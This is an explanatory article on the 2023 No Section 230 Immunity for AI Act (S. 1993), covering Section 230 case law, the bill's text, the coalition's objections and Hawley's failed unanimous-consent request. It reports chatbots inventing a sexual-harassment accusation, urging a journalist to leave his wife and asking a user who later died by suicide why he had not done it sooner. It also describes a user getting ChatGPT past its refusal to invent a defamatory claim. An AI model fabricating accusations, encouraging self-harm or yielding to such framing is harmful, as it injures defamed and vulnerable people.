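# The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act: the 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal bill and its blocked passage

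## Section 230 and the dispute over AI output before June 2023

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) was a two-clause bill in the US Senate. It would have denied internet services the protection of Section 230, the main American law on liability for online content, in cases involving generative AI. Generative AI systems produce new text, images or audio from a prompt. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 14 June 2023. On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill never left committee.

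### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to undo a New York court ruling from the previous year. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted the history in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Prodigy, an early online service, deleted some offensive messages from its boards but left up a libelous one. The New York court reasoned that by policing its boards at all, Prodigy had become a publisher, like a newspaper, and was liable for the defamatory messages it missed. CompuServe, a rival that had no opportunity to review what it carried, had escaped liability in a similar case. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day, and it argued that if it had to choose between being liable for all of them and deleting none, it would delete none. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without taking on that liability.

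The statute appears in federal law as the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Five of its parts matter for the bill:

- Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.
- Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects providers and users who voluntarily, and in good faith, restrict access to material they consider objectionable.
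- Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects those who give other people the technical means to restrict such material, for example the makers of filtering software.
- Subsection (e) holds the exceptions. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain sex-trafficking claims. The same subsection overrides state laws that are inconsistent with Section 230 and leaves consistent ones in force.
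- Subsection (f) defines the terms. An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives multiple users access to a server, which takes in most websites and apps. An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information.

A company can host its users' writing and also publish its own. Section 230 protects it only for what its users write.

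If a woman falsely claims on a social network that her former landlord is a convicted thief, the landlord can sue her because she wrote the post. He cannot hold the network liable as the post's publisher, or a second user who merely reposts it, because (c)(1) covers users as well as providers. If the network's own staff write the same accusation in a newsletter, the network is the information content provider and he can sue it.

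For the network, winning early matters almost as much as winning. It can raise (c)(1) in a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge asks whether the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else supplied the content. The judge can often answer all three questions from the complaint alone. The good-faith protection in (c)(2)(A) is less useful at this stage. The R Street Institute (2023) and other opponents of the bill explained in a letter to Senate leaders that good faith depends on facts, so a service relying on it may have to go through expensive evidence-gathering even when it is in the right. The Ninth Circuit judges raised the same concern in 2008, writing that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" without early dismissal.

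A defendant that loses Section 230 protection can still win the case, because the plaintiff must prove defamation, negligence or whatever other claim the suit rests on. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, makes this point explicitly.

### The material contribution test

Section 230 does not define "development", so it leaves open how much help with content turns a host into a co-author. Several courts have adopted the answer given in the Roommates.com case.

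Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. To join, users had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and state their preferences about the same three things. The site offered ready-made answers in drop-down menus. It used the answers to build profile pages, filter search results and decide which listings to email each user. Registration ended with a blank box, headed "Additional Comments", where users could describe themselves and the roommate they wanted. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that the site broke federal and California housing discrimination laws.

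The Ninth Circuit denied Section 230 protection for the questions, the profile pages built from the compulsory answers, and the search and email systems. The company had written the questions and the permitted answers, and it used people's answers to hide listings from them. The court allowed protection for the comments box, where some users had demanded a white roommate or refused to live with Muslims, because the company published the comments as written and had not asked for such statements.

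The majority held that "development" of content means "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", not merely augmenting it. In one of the majority's examples, an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's libelous message keeps the immunity, but loses it by removing the word "not" from a message that a person "did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel. The majority added that courts should resolve close cases in favor of the service. Three judges dissented in part, complaining that the ruling offered "no bright lines" and endangered any site that sorts or searches what its users post. In a 2012 opinion in the same dispute, the Ninth Circuit stressed that its 2008 ruling had decided only the immunity question, not whether the site broke housing law.

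The Congressional Research Service discusses two other appeals cases that show how courts have applied Section 230 when software or a business processes other people's material. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued Google because a search result ran fragments of a web page together and seemed to link him to a case of indecency with a child. Google won because its automated trimming had not contributed materially to the alleged defamation. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold confidential telephone records that outside researchers had obtained. The court treated the site as a developer, even though the records came from third parties, because it had paid for them knowing that it would disclose them unlawfully.

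In April 2023 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had falsely accused a named law professor of sexually harassing a student and had cited a Post article as evidence. OpenAI's own system produced the defamatory allegation, so its role looks much more like that of an editor who deletes "not" from a sentence than one who fixes the spelling.

Other answers are harder to classify. A chatbot that reproduces two sentences from a newspaper, with a link, does something close to what Google did in *O'Kroley*. A user who types out a libel and asks for it in rhyming couplets has supplied the unlawful part. Scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service describe a spectrum from "a retrieval search engine", which is more likely to be protected, to "a creative engine", which is less likely to be. On that view, a court has to look at the particular output and claim, so the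 same product could be protected in one case but not in another.

### The arguments of early 2023

The argument for liability rested mostly on the words "in part" in the definition of an information content provider. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, technology policy scholar Matt Perault (2023) wrote that it was hard to imagine a court finding that a language model that drafts text on request does not develop that text at least in part. He contrasted this with Twitter, which does not draft its users' tweets, and Google Search, whose results mostly point to existing websites. He allowed that a model that only ranked search results or highlighted passages in them might still qualify for immunity.

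The two men who wrote Section 230, Democratic senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and former Republican congressman Christopher Cox of California, agreed with him. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes Cox telling The Washington Post in March that when someone challenges ChatGPT's content as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." In May, he explained in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023) that the law starts from the premise that whoever creates content is liable for it, and that there was "no question that the computer is creating some original content". He thought it made no difference that an algorithm did the writing, since people would be responsible in the end. The pair repeated the position that September, writing in *The authors of Section 230* (Wyden and Cox, 2023) that applications like ChatGPT "by definition,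 create content". Their opinion carries weight because they know the text well, but it does not bind a court, and neither of them had chatbots in mind in 1996.

Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, took the other side in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that ChatGPT was "functionally akin" to search engines and autocomplete because it predicts a plausible continuation of a user's prompt from text that other people wrote. Courts had already protected Google's snippets, as in *O'Kroley*. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a federal trial court went further and protected a search engine's automatically generated search suggestions, reasoning that they showed only that other people had connected the plaintiff's name with those words. Miers also compared the prompt box to the "Additional Comments"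 box on Roommates.com, an empty field with no request for unlawful content. She added that OpenAI had built guardrails to refuse bad requests, which was the kind of self-policing Congress had meant to encourage. She accepted that a company that hard-coded unlawful answers would probably lose its protection.

The comparison with search is weakest where it matters most, when a model invents a crime. The snippet and autocomplete cases depended on a finding that the offending material, or at least the association between a name and a word, came from somebody else, and an invented crime has no such source. Miers partly conceded this in the comments under her own article, writing that the argument from remixed text was not the strongest one and that she preferred to say content creation rests with the user who provides the query. That argument works for the libel in couplets, but much less well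 when a person asks an ordinary question and gets a fabricated scandal in reply, and it would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh raised this last objection in a 2023 paper. In a passage that Brown quotes, he wrote that immunity for libelous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". In the landlord's case, by contrast, Section 230 protects one defendant but still leaves him another to sue. By early 2026 Miers had changed her position and was telling Brown that AI providers are at least partial creators of what their systems generate, which places them outside Section 230.

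The two camps were closer on policy than their headlines suggest. Perault thought the law did not protect chatbots, but he worried about the consequences. He warned that companies facing suits under fifty states' laws would restrict their products, and that small firms would struggle to pay for lawyers whom Google and Microsoft could easily afford. Miers quoted that passage with approval and added that, without immunity, people could bait a chatbot into giving unlawful answers and then sue over them. Perault preferred a temporary, narrow immunity written specifically for language models. It could expire after two years, and researchers would gather evidence in the meantime. *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from the think tank ITIF, went further and urged Congress to expand Section 230 to cover AI-generated content. So by the spring of 2023, there were already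 proposals for legislation that would do the opposite of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

### *Gonzalez v. Google*

The Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230 when it heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. The plaintiffs wanted to hold Google liable under an anti-terrorism law over ISIS videos on YouTube, and the issue was whether Section 230 protected the site's recommendation algorithms.

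Justice Neil Gorsuch raised generative AI while testing the Ninth Circuit's "neutral tools" rule, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. Under that rule, a service that handles all content by the same neutral criteria does not become the developer of that content. Gorsuch understood the plaintiffs' lawyer to be arguing that the rule fails because AI can generate content even when it follows neutral rules. "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said. He added that such content went beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", activities he read subsection (f) as protecting, and was "not protected".

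Commentators often quoted that line. Perault, writing the same week, reported it as a statement that language models would likely fall outside Section 230. But Gorsuch's next words were "Let's assume that's right," and he went on to ask what would follow for YouTube's recommendations. The remark has no legal force, though it shows that one justice found the idea natural enough to use as a premise. Justice Elena Kagan doubted that the Court should be redrawing the statute at all. She said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the internet" and suggested that changing the system might be a job for Congress.

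The Court did not rule on Section 230. On 18 May it unanimously rejected a parallel claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, finding that the platforms had not aided terrorism by hosting the videos. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Gonzalez* had conceded that their allegations were materially identical, as the law firm Covington (2023) noted, so the Court sent that case back to the lower court in a three-page unsigned opinion. It declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint that stated "little, if any, plausible claim for relief" (quoted by Courthouse News). Google and Twitter won without the immunity, and the Court left open where hosting ends and creating begins, for algorithms or for chatbots.

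### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Two days before that decision, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on AI in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that they led as chair and ranking member. Blumenthal opened it by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a software clone of his voice. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then said that AI companies and their clients should be liable when they cause harm. "We should not repeat our past mistakes," he said. "For example, Section 230." He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice.

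None of the three witnesses mentioned Section 230 in an opening statement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models, and said that companies had their own responsibility regardless of what Congress did. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, came closest to the liability problem when he told the senators about the law professor and the nonexistent newspaper article, but he used the story to show how unreliable the systems were and did not discuss who should be liable.

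The two senators introduced their bill four weeks later. That week, Gizmodo reported, Blumenthal told another hearing that Congress needed to "clarify Section 230 to say it does not apply to AI". Axios' *First look*, which was first to report the bill, noted that legal experts disagreed about whether Section 230 protected AI companies at all. The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023), reflects both opinions. Its second paragraph presents the bill as a clarification that Section 230 will not apply to claims based on generative AI, which is how Cox and Wyden already read the law. Further down, a summary describes a clause that "strips immunity from AI companies", which implies that the companies already have immunity.

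## The bill's text and what it would have changed

S. 1993, formally titled *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, is a two-page U.S. Senate bill that would have added an exception to subsection (e) of Section 230 and a definition to subsection (f). Its text does not include the name its sponsors used in public, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The word "waive" in the formal title, like "strips immunity" in the sponsors' summary, implies that AI companies already had protection.

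### The exception and the definition

The bill would have added an exception to Section 230 as paragraph (e)(6). The exception would have applied to federal and state civil claims and criminal charges against companies that run interactive computer services, if the "conduct underlying the claim or charge" involved generative AI and the AI's "use or provision" was "by the interactive computer service". In those cases, a company would have kept only Section 230's protection for removing objectionable material in good faith, under (c)(2)(A).

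The bill's wording closely follows the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, 47 U.S.C. 230(e)(5), but the 2018 exception is much narrower. It covers civil claims under one named federal statute and state charges that match one of two named federal crimes, and the underlying conduct must amount to the crime. S. 1993 covered every kind of claim and required only that the conduct "involve" generative AI.

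The definition, new paragraph (f)(5), covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The bill does not define "novel" or "artificial intelligence system". Because the definition depends on a system's capabilities, it includes a language model used only to sort messages. A defendant might have argued that the "and" excludes a text-only model, but both sponsors and critics assumed that the definition covered chatbots.

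The bill's main effect would have been on state law. Section 230 currently overrides state laws that conflict with it, and the bill would have ended that wherever the exception applied. State criminal charges, state claims such as defamation and negligence, and federal civil claims could all have gone ahead. The bill would not have changed federal criminal prosecutions, which Section 230 does not restrict.

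The makers of AI filters would have lost the protection of (c)(2)(B), which is the obvious defense when a company supplies a language model that schools use to block web pages and the owner of a blocked page sues the company. Users, whom (c)(1) protects alongside providers, would have kept all their existing immunity, because the exception applied only to claims against providers.

The bill had no effective date. The 2018 sex-trafficking law took effect on the day of enactment and expressly covered earlier conduct. It also preserved any lawsuit that Section 230 had not previously blocked, and it declared that Congress had never meant to protect sites that promote sex trafficking. S. 1993 had no equivalent provisions. A court would have had to decide whether it applied to chatbot answers given before enactment, and the defendant could have argued that the new exception implied Section 230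 had protected chatbots until then. *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, a Techdirt column carried by Above the Law, drew the same inference about the sponsors, asking why they needed a bill if AI companies had no immunity.

### The sponsors' claim and their wider program

The bill's text creates no cause of action and sets no safety standard that a company could breach. In its announcement, however, Senator Hawley's office also promised that the bill would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue", and Axios incorrectly reported this as a separate provision.

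People could already sue over AI output. A radio host brought a defamation suit against OpenAI in the same month, and the Congressional Research Service noted that by late December OpenAI had not raised Section 230 in its defense. The bill would have removed that possible defense, helping people with good claims that a court would otherwise dismiss under Section 230. It would not have created a claim where state law provided none. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Congress could go further by creating a new right to sue over AI output and setting out what a plaintiff would have to prove.

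The announcement's one example of harm was deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. If a man made a fake video of his ex-wife with one company's online tool and posted it on another company's social network, the toolmaker would lose its Section 230 immunity under the bill. The network would normally keep its immunity, because it neither used nor provided the AI that made the video. The official summary on GovInfo (2023), the government's publications site, leaves out the words "by the interactive computer service", which makes the exception sound wider than it was.

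Both sponsors wanted a new right to sue, along with other AI rules. A week before the bill, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), from the senator's office, put private rights of action first among five principles. The others were limits on harvesting personal data, age limits, a block on AI technology moving to and from China, and licenses for companies working on generative models. In The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence* (2023), Hawley called the individual right to sue "a powerful way to check the company's power". His bill would not have created that right, but it would have removed an obstacle to it. Blumenthal described the bill as "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI".

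Three months later, in September 2023, Senator Blumenthal's office published a wider plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, along with export controls, disclosure rules and protections for children. Its liability section proposed private rights of action and "clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I." This was broader than the bill, which covered only generative AI. The framework also proposed that Congress prohibit some harms directly, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and act where existing laws were "insufficient", a problem that removing an immunity cannot fix.

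*Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, published in December by the free-market think tank R Street, attacked the bill together with the proposed agency and licenses. S. 1993 contained neither, so a senator could have supported it while opposing the rest of the framework.

### Four cases

*S. 1993, "No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act"* (2023), the letter that R Street and other groups sent to Senate leaders on 11 December, contains the fullest set of drafting objections. The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at TechFreedom, which also signed, said the bill "draws a line with a backhoe rather than a scalpel". The four cases in the table help test that complaint. For each case, the table gives the likely outcome of the Section 230 defense, not of the whole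 lawsuit.

| Case | Existing law | Under S. 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a crime | Defense probably fails | Defense fails |
| A musician has an AI tool sing his own libelous lyrics | Toolmaker's defense probably succeeds | Defense fails |
| A person posts a libel on a network that offers AI writing help | Defense succeeds if the person wrote the accusation | Depends on whether the person used the tool |
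| A platform removes a post that a language model flagged | Defense often succeeds under (c)(1) | Only (c)(2)(A) remains |

If a chatbot falsely told a tenant that her landlord had gone to prison for theft, the company behind it would probably have no Section 230 immunity even under current law, because nobody else supplied the accusation. No court had ruled on the point when the coalition wrote, however. The bill would have settled it, so the landlord could have tried to prove defamation without first arguing over who created the statement. The company could still have defended itself, perhaps by arguing, as Above the Law suggested, that an algorithm cannot know a statement is false, or that nobody believed the answer. In this case, the bill would have done roughly what its sponsors promised.

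In the coalition's example, a musician writes lyrics that libel someone, and an online tool sings them in a synthetic voice. Everything defamatory is in the words he typed, so the toolmaker can compare itself to an editor who corrects spelling. Courts have repeatedly let services make minor changes to other people's material without losing immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*. The comparison is imperfect because the tool made a new recording. The bill would have prevented the toolmaker from making this argument.

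R Street's coalition added that the toolmaker could lose immunity even if the tool had not produced the vocals, because it was capable of producing them. That is right if the musician used the same AI system for something else in the song, such as the drums. It is probably wrong if he uploaded a finished recording to a site that also offered the tool. The word "capable" describes the AI system, but the conduct behind the claim must still involve using or providing that system.

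R Street tried a harder version on ChatGPT. The chatbot refused to write a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. But when told to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason, it described a rare allergy and labeled the answer as fiction. A malicious user could cut the disclaimers and post the rest. That user would have supplied the premise and the bad intent, and the model the invented detail. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Brown quotes, suggested that the law might end up treating the two as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Miers told Brown that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. S. 1993 made no allowance for safeguards, so even a company that had worked hard to prevent libel would have lost Section 230 immunity.

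A man posts on a social network that his neighbor is a thief. Section 230 plainly protects the network today if he ignored its AI writing tool, and very probably does if the tool only fixed his grammar. If the tool invented a burglary to make the post more vivid, the network is probably a co-author and therefore unprotected. The bill would have removed the network's defense in the burglary case, and probably in the grammar case too, because its text did not require that the AI's contribution be what made the post unlawful.

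The coalition claimed that the network could also face liability for posts by people who never touched the tool. That depends on the phrase "conduct underlying the claim", which the Ninth Circuit had already interpreted in *Jane Does v. Reddit, Inc.* (2022). Victims and parents had sued Reddit over sexual images of children that its users had posted. They argued that the 2018 exception applied because the users had committed the trafficking crime. The court disagreed, holding that the underlying conduct meant the website's own conduct, and that the facts underlying a claim are those "most important to proving the claim". In the neighbor's case, those facts concern the network's publication of the post, not a writing tool that the man never opened.

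That is a good but incomplete answer to the coalition's broadest claim. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow the Reddit ruling, and "involves" is a looser word than the "constitutes" in the 2018 exception. The neighbor's lawyer could also allege that the network used a language model to recommend the post to thousands of people, which would make the AI part of the network's own conduct.

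The objection is strongest when a platform removes a post. Suppose a language model flags a post as harassment, the platform deletes it, and the writer sues for breach of contract. Courts often dismiss such suits under (c)(1), although the Congressional Research Service reports disagreement over whether it applies when the plaintiff wrote the material. Under the bill, the platform would lose that protection because the conduct underlying the claim is its own deletion of the post, which involved its use of generative AI. This would be true whether the model wrote an explanation or just answered yes or no, and even though the plaintiff is not a victim of anything an AI created. The Reddit ruling does not help the platform. It would have only (c)(2)(A) left, and that provision's good-faith test makes early dismissal harder.

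The model could also make the opposite mistake and let a libel through, and the victim could sue the platform for negligent moderation. Using the model could then leave the platform worse off than a rival that never screened its posts. Prodigy was in much the same position in 1995, when the New York court counted its "automatic software screening program" among the reasons for treating it as a publisher.

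R Street's coalition went too far in another moderation example, which suggested that OpenAI might lose (c)(1) immunity merely for using GPT-4 to refine the wording of its content policies. In a lawsuit over a deleted post, how the company drafted its rules would rarely be among the facts most important to proving the claim.

### The remaining objections

The coalition said the definition covered predictive text and autocorrect, and perhaps spellcheckers. NetChoice, a technology trade association, had made a similar complaint in *Lawmakers' Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation* when the bill came out. That reading is plausible, since a keyboard that suggests the next few words produces text from what a person types. But the suggestion would have to matter to the legal claim for the bill to apply, and few libel suits depend on autocorrect. Search suggestions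 are a more realistic worry, because the bill could have reversed the result in *Obado* and in a similar case that the Congressional Research Service cites.

R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* overstates the danger. In one example, Google is liable for tax fraud because its Gemini model corrected the grammar in a fraudster's documents. But losing Section 230 immunity does not make anyone guilty of fraud, and the statute is no defense to a federal tax prosecution. In another, phone makers are potentially liable for every photograph, though a camera working on its own is hardly an online service that Section 230 would protect. The example of Grammarly polishing a user's libel about Taylor Swift is more plausible, because Section 230 might well protect the company now.

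The words "by the interactive computer service" seem to protect a network whose users bring in AI text from elsewhere. The coalition replied that a network often cannot tell where text came from, because people copy text out of its own tool and paste it back later. A plaintiff could therefore allege that the network's AI was involved and force the network to gather evidence to disprove it. Judges accept plausible allegations as true on a motion to dismiss, but they need not accept bare assertions. The Reddit plaintiffs lost at that stage because they had not plausibly alleged the necessary conduct by Reddit.

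On state law, the coalition pointed to a Texas bill introduced in March 2023 that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion pills and exposed services that let Texans see such information to civil suits. Section 230 would have blocked its enforcement against a website that merely hosted a user's post. The coalition wrote that S. 1993 would lift that barrier for any post on any service that offers generative AI tools, but here the coalition again ignored the limit in "conduct underlying". S. 1993 would, however, have lifted the barrier for an AI-written search summary, and perhaps for a post that an AI moderator had approved. The First Amendment might still have protected the speaker, but that defense is slower and less certain.

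The coalition also objected that a user who manipulates ChatGPT into a defamatory answer could repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. The bill did leave users' protection unchanged, but (c)(1) covers a user only for information that someone else provided, and a person who prompted the libel on purpose is at least partly responsible for it. A stranger who finds the answer and shares it has a much better defense, as he already would under existing law if a human had written it.

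### Narrower wording

Congress had narrowed an exception to Section 230 before. The first House version of the 2018 law would have lifted immunity for every civil sex-trafficking claim against a website, as the Ninth Circuit recounted in the Reddit case. An industry witness warned of "a deluge of frivolous litigation", and the Senate rewrote the exception to cover only websites that knowingly facilitate trafficking.

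The obvious way to fix S. 1993 was to limit its exception to claims over content that the provider's own AI generated. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, drew a similar line before the Senate Commerce Committee (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). He said that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts its users' AI-made posts, but should not protect a company from claims over its own model's output. Limiting the bill's exception this way would restore (c)(1) protection to a platform that deletes a flagged post, while claims over a crime that a chatbot invented would stay outside Section 230.

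The musician's toolmaker would still be exposed to liability because its AI generated the recording. To protect it, the exception would also have to require that the AI contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The coalition criticized the bill for lacking this limit. But judges already apply it through the material contribution test, so a bill with both limits would have done little more than confirm that an AI company is responsible for what its model adds.

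Neither limit would stop a state from punishing a chatbot's own answers about abortion pills. Congress could prevent this by listing the claims it wanted to allow, as it did in 2018. It could also confine the exception to federal law, but then the bill would not help the landlord with the invented prison record, because defamation is a matter of state law.

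## The attempt to pass the bill in December 2023 and Ted Cruz's objection

The Senate Commerce Committee could have narrowed the bill along these lines, but it never took the bill up. The Senate had referred S. 1993 to the committee on 14 June 2023, and by December the committee had held no hearing. The sponsors led a Judiciary subcommittee, which could hold hearings about AI but could not send this bill to the floor. Hawley therefore tried to bypass the Commerce Committee by asking the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent.

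### Unanimous consent and the hotline

A senator seeking unanimous consent reads a request on the Senate floor. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the request takes effect at once. The procedure "does not involve a vote" (Congressional Research Service, *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*, 2026). Senators often use it to take a bill away from its committee and pass it without debate (Congressional Research Service, *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor*, 2017).

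Because one objection is enough to stop a request, party leaders usually check for objections first. Each party's cloakroom, the office that keeps its senators informed about floor business, alerts them to the bill, mostly by email. Senate staff call this system the hotline. A senator who tells the leadership that he or she would object places a "hold" on the bill. If no one responds, the bill has cleared the hotline, but it has not passed until someone makes the request on the floor. Opponents of S. 1993 used "hotline" loosely to mean the whole attempt to pass the bill.

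A unanimous consent request takes a few minutes, and Hawley's other options were poor. The Senate normally takes up only bills on its calendar, and most bills get there when a committee reports them. Hawley could have introduced a copy of S. 1993 and used Senate Rule XIV to put it straight on the calendar. By custom, however, the majority leader, who in 2023 was New York Democrat Chuck Schumer, decides which bills to bring up from the calendar. If Schumer had moved to take up the bill, opponents could have debated the motion indefinitely unless 60 senators voted to end debate, and could then have done the same with the bill itself.

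A request that is likely to fail can still be worth making, because the senator gets to make a speech and an opponent has to object in public. Hawley had made such a request in September 2020 for a bill to let people sue social media companies for selectively censoring political speech. Next TV's *Hawley Slams Big Tech in Call for Bill Vote* called that attempt "almost certain to fail" and more of a chance to attack the companies from the Senate floor. Wyden, the co-author of Section 230, objected at once and complained that Hawley had not warned him.

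### The opposition letter

In 2023 the bill's opponents had about a week's notice that Hawley would try to pass it. R Street published its attack on the bill on 6 December, and that week Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote, in the column that Above the Law carried, that he was hearing Hawley would try "either today or tomorrow". The following week, Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* reported that Hawley had held off and would try at 5:30 that afternoon, but he did not try then either.

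TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organized the coalition letter of 11 December to Schumer and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell. It sent the letter ahead of the expected hotline, according to its press release, TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk*. The published versions have different signatories, probably because groups kept joining. The R Street Institute posted a copy with ten organizations, and TechFreedom's release the next day named 13. CCIA (2023), a trade association for computer and communications companies, published the fullest version, with 14:

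- Civil liberties and digital rights groups: the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.
- Free-market and taxpayer groups: Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.
- Industry groups: the Chamber of Progress, CCIA, and the Software & Information Industry Association.
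- Others: the Association of Research Libraries, TechFreedom, and the Copia Institute, which is Masnick's own organization.

Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, signed as an individual. The industry groups had an obvious financial interest in the outcome, but the librarians and the American Civil Liberties Union did not.

Besides criticizing the bill's drafting, the coalition complained that it would cut off the debate over whether Section 230 protected AI output. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, objected to "a rushed hotline process without adequate debate". But the letter could not stop the bill unless a senator objected. Masnick later recalled in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* that he had heard Cruz or Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, might do so, and that no Democrat was interested.

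### Hawley's case

Hawley went to the floor on Wednesday 13 December, while the Senate was working on the annual defense bill. The exchange is on pages S5931 to S5933 of that day's Congressional Record, in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

Hawley mainly argued that technology companies should be treated like other companies. He asked whether the biggest technology companies would be the only ones in the country "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do". He said parents could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder and should also be able to sue a company whose chatbot harmed their child. He called Section 230 a government subsidy worth billions of dollars a year. He said his bill contained no regulation or new standards and would only make these companies "liable like any other company".

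Most of his examples concerned chatbots. Microsoft's Bing had told a married journalist that he was not in love with his wife and should leave her. Another chatbot had asked a user, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?", and the user had killed himself. Hawley said that 58 percent of children had used generative AI in the past year, and almost 30 percent had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health problems. Whenever something went wrong, he said, the companies told the Judiciary Committee that it was an anomaly and they had fixed it.

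He then asked the Senate to discharge the Commerce Committee from considering S. 1993, take up the bill immediately, and treat it as "read a third time and passed". This would have ruled out amendments, because senators cannot amend a bill after its third reading. He also asked the Senate to set aside in advance any motion to reconsider, which would have made the decision final. If nobody had objected, the bill would have gone to the House of Representatives, where its prospects were unclear.

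Hawley said in his speech that a parent could do nothing in court about a chatbot that had recommended suicide to a child. But he also said he had asked every company witness before the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered their AI, and that "they all said no". If the witnesses were right, Section 230 was not keeping parents out of court. The radio host had already sued OpenAI six months earlier.

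Hawley could have made a narrower argument without the contradiction. A witness's answer in a hearing does not stop a company from raising Section 230 when someone sues it, and no court had yet decided the question, so Congress could remove the doubt by writing the companies' answer into law. Hawley came close to this argument when he followed the testimony with "let's put that to the test". But he was also telling the Senate that parents had no rights at all, which treated the question as settled. His office was as inconsistent as it had been in June. In its press release that day, *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), it said the bill would "clarify" the law. Early the next year, in *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves*, it wrote that AI companies had a government deal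 that "currently shields them".

The baby powder comparison works best for a chatbot's own words. A company whose chatbot urges someone to die has supplied the harmful words itself, just as a company that sells contaminated powder is selling its own product. Section 230 probably already gave the least protection in such cases. The comparison does not fit a website that hosts a stranger's post, or a platform that deletes a post after a language model flags it, and the bill would have reached some of those cases too. Hawley talked about Big Tech throughout, but S. 1993 had no size threshold. Masnick pointed out that Section 230 has none either.

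Masnick also asked what the journalist in the Bing example could have sued Microsoft for. "Is there something illegal about a bot telling you it loves you?" he wrote. He noted that the journalist, Kevin Roose of The New York Times, had pushed the chatbot repeatedly and got these answers only late in a very long conversation. Masnick was right about this example, because Roose was an adult who suffered no obvious legal injury, and the bill would not have helped him.

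He was too quick to say the same about the suicide. Relatives can sue over a death caused by negligence, and the difficult questions would be whether the company owed the user a duty of care and whether the chatbot's messages caused his suicide. Masnick doubted that anyone could know whether the messages caused it. The family might lose for that reason, but they should still be allowed to sue. Hawley conceded that parents in general might lose such suits: "They may win; they may not."

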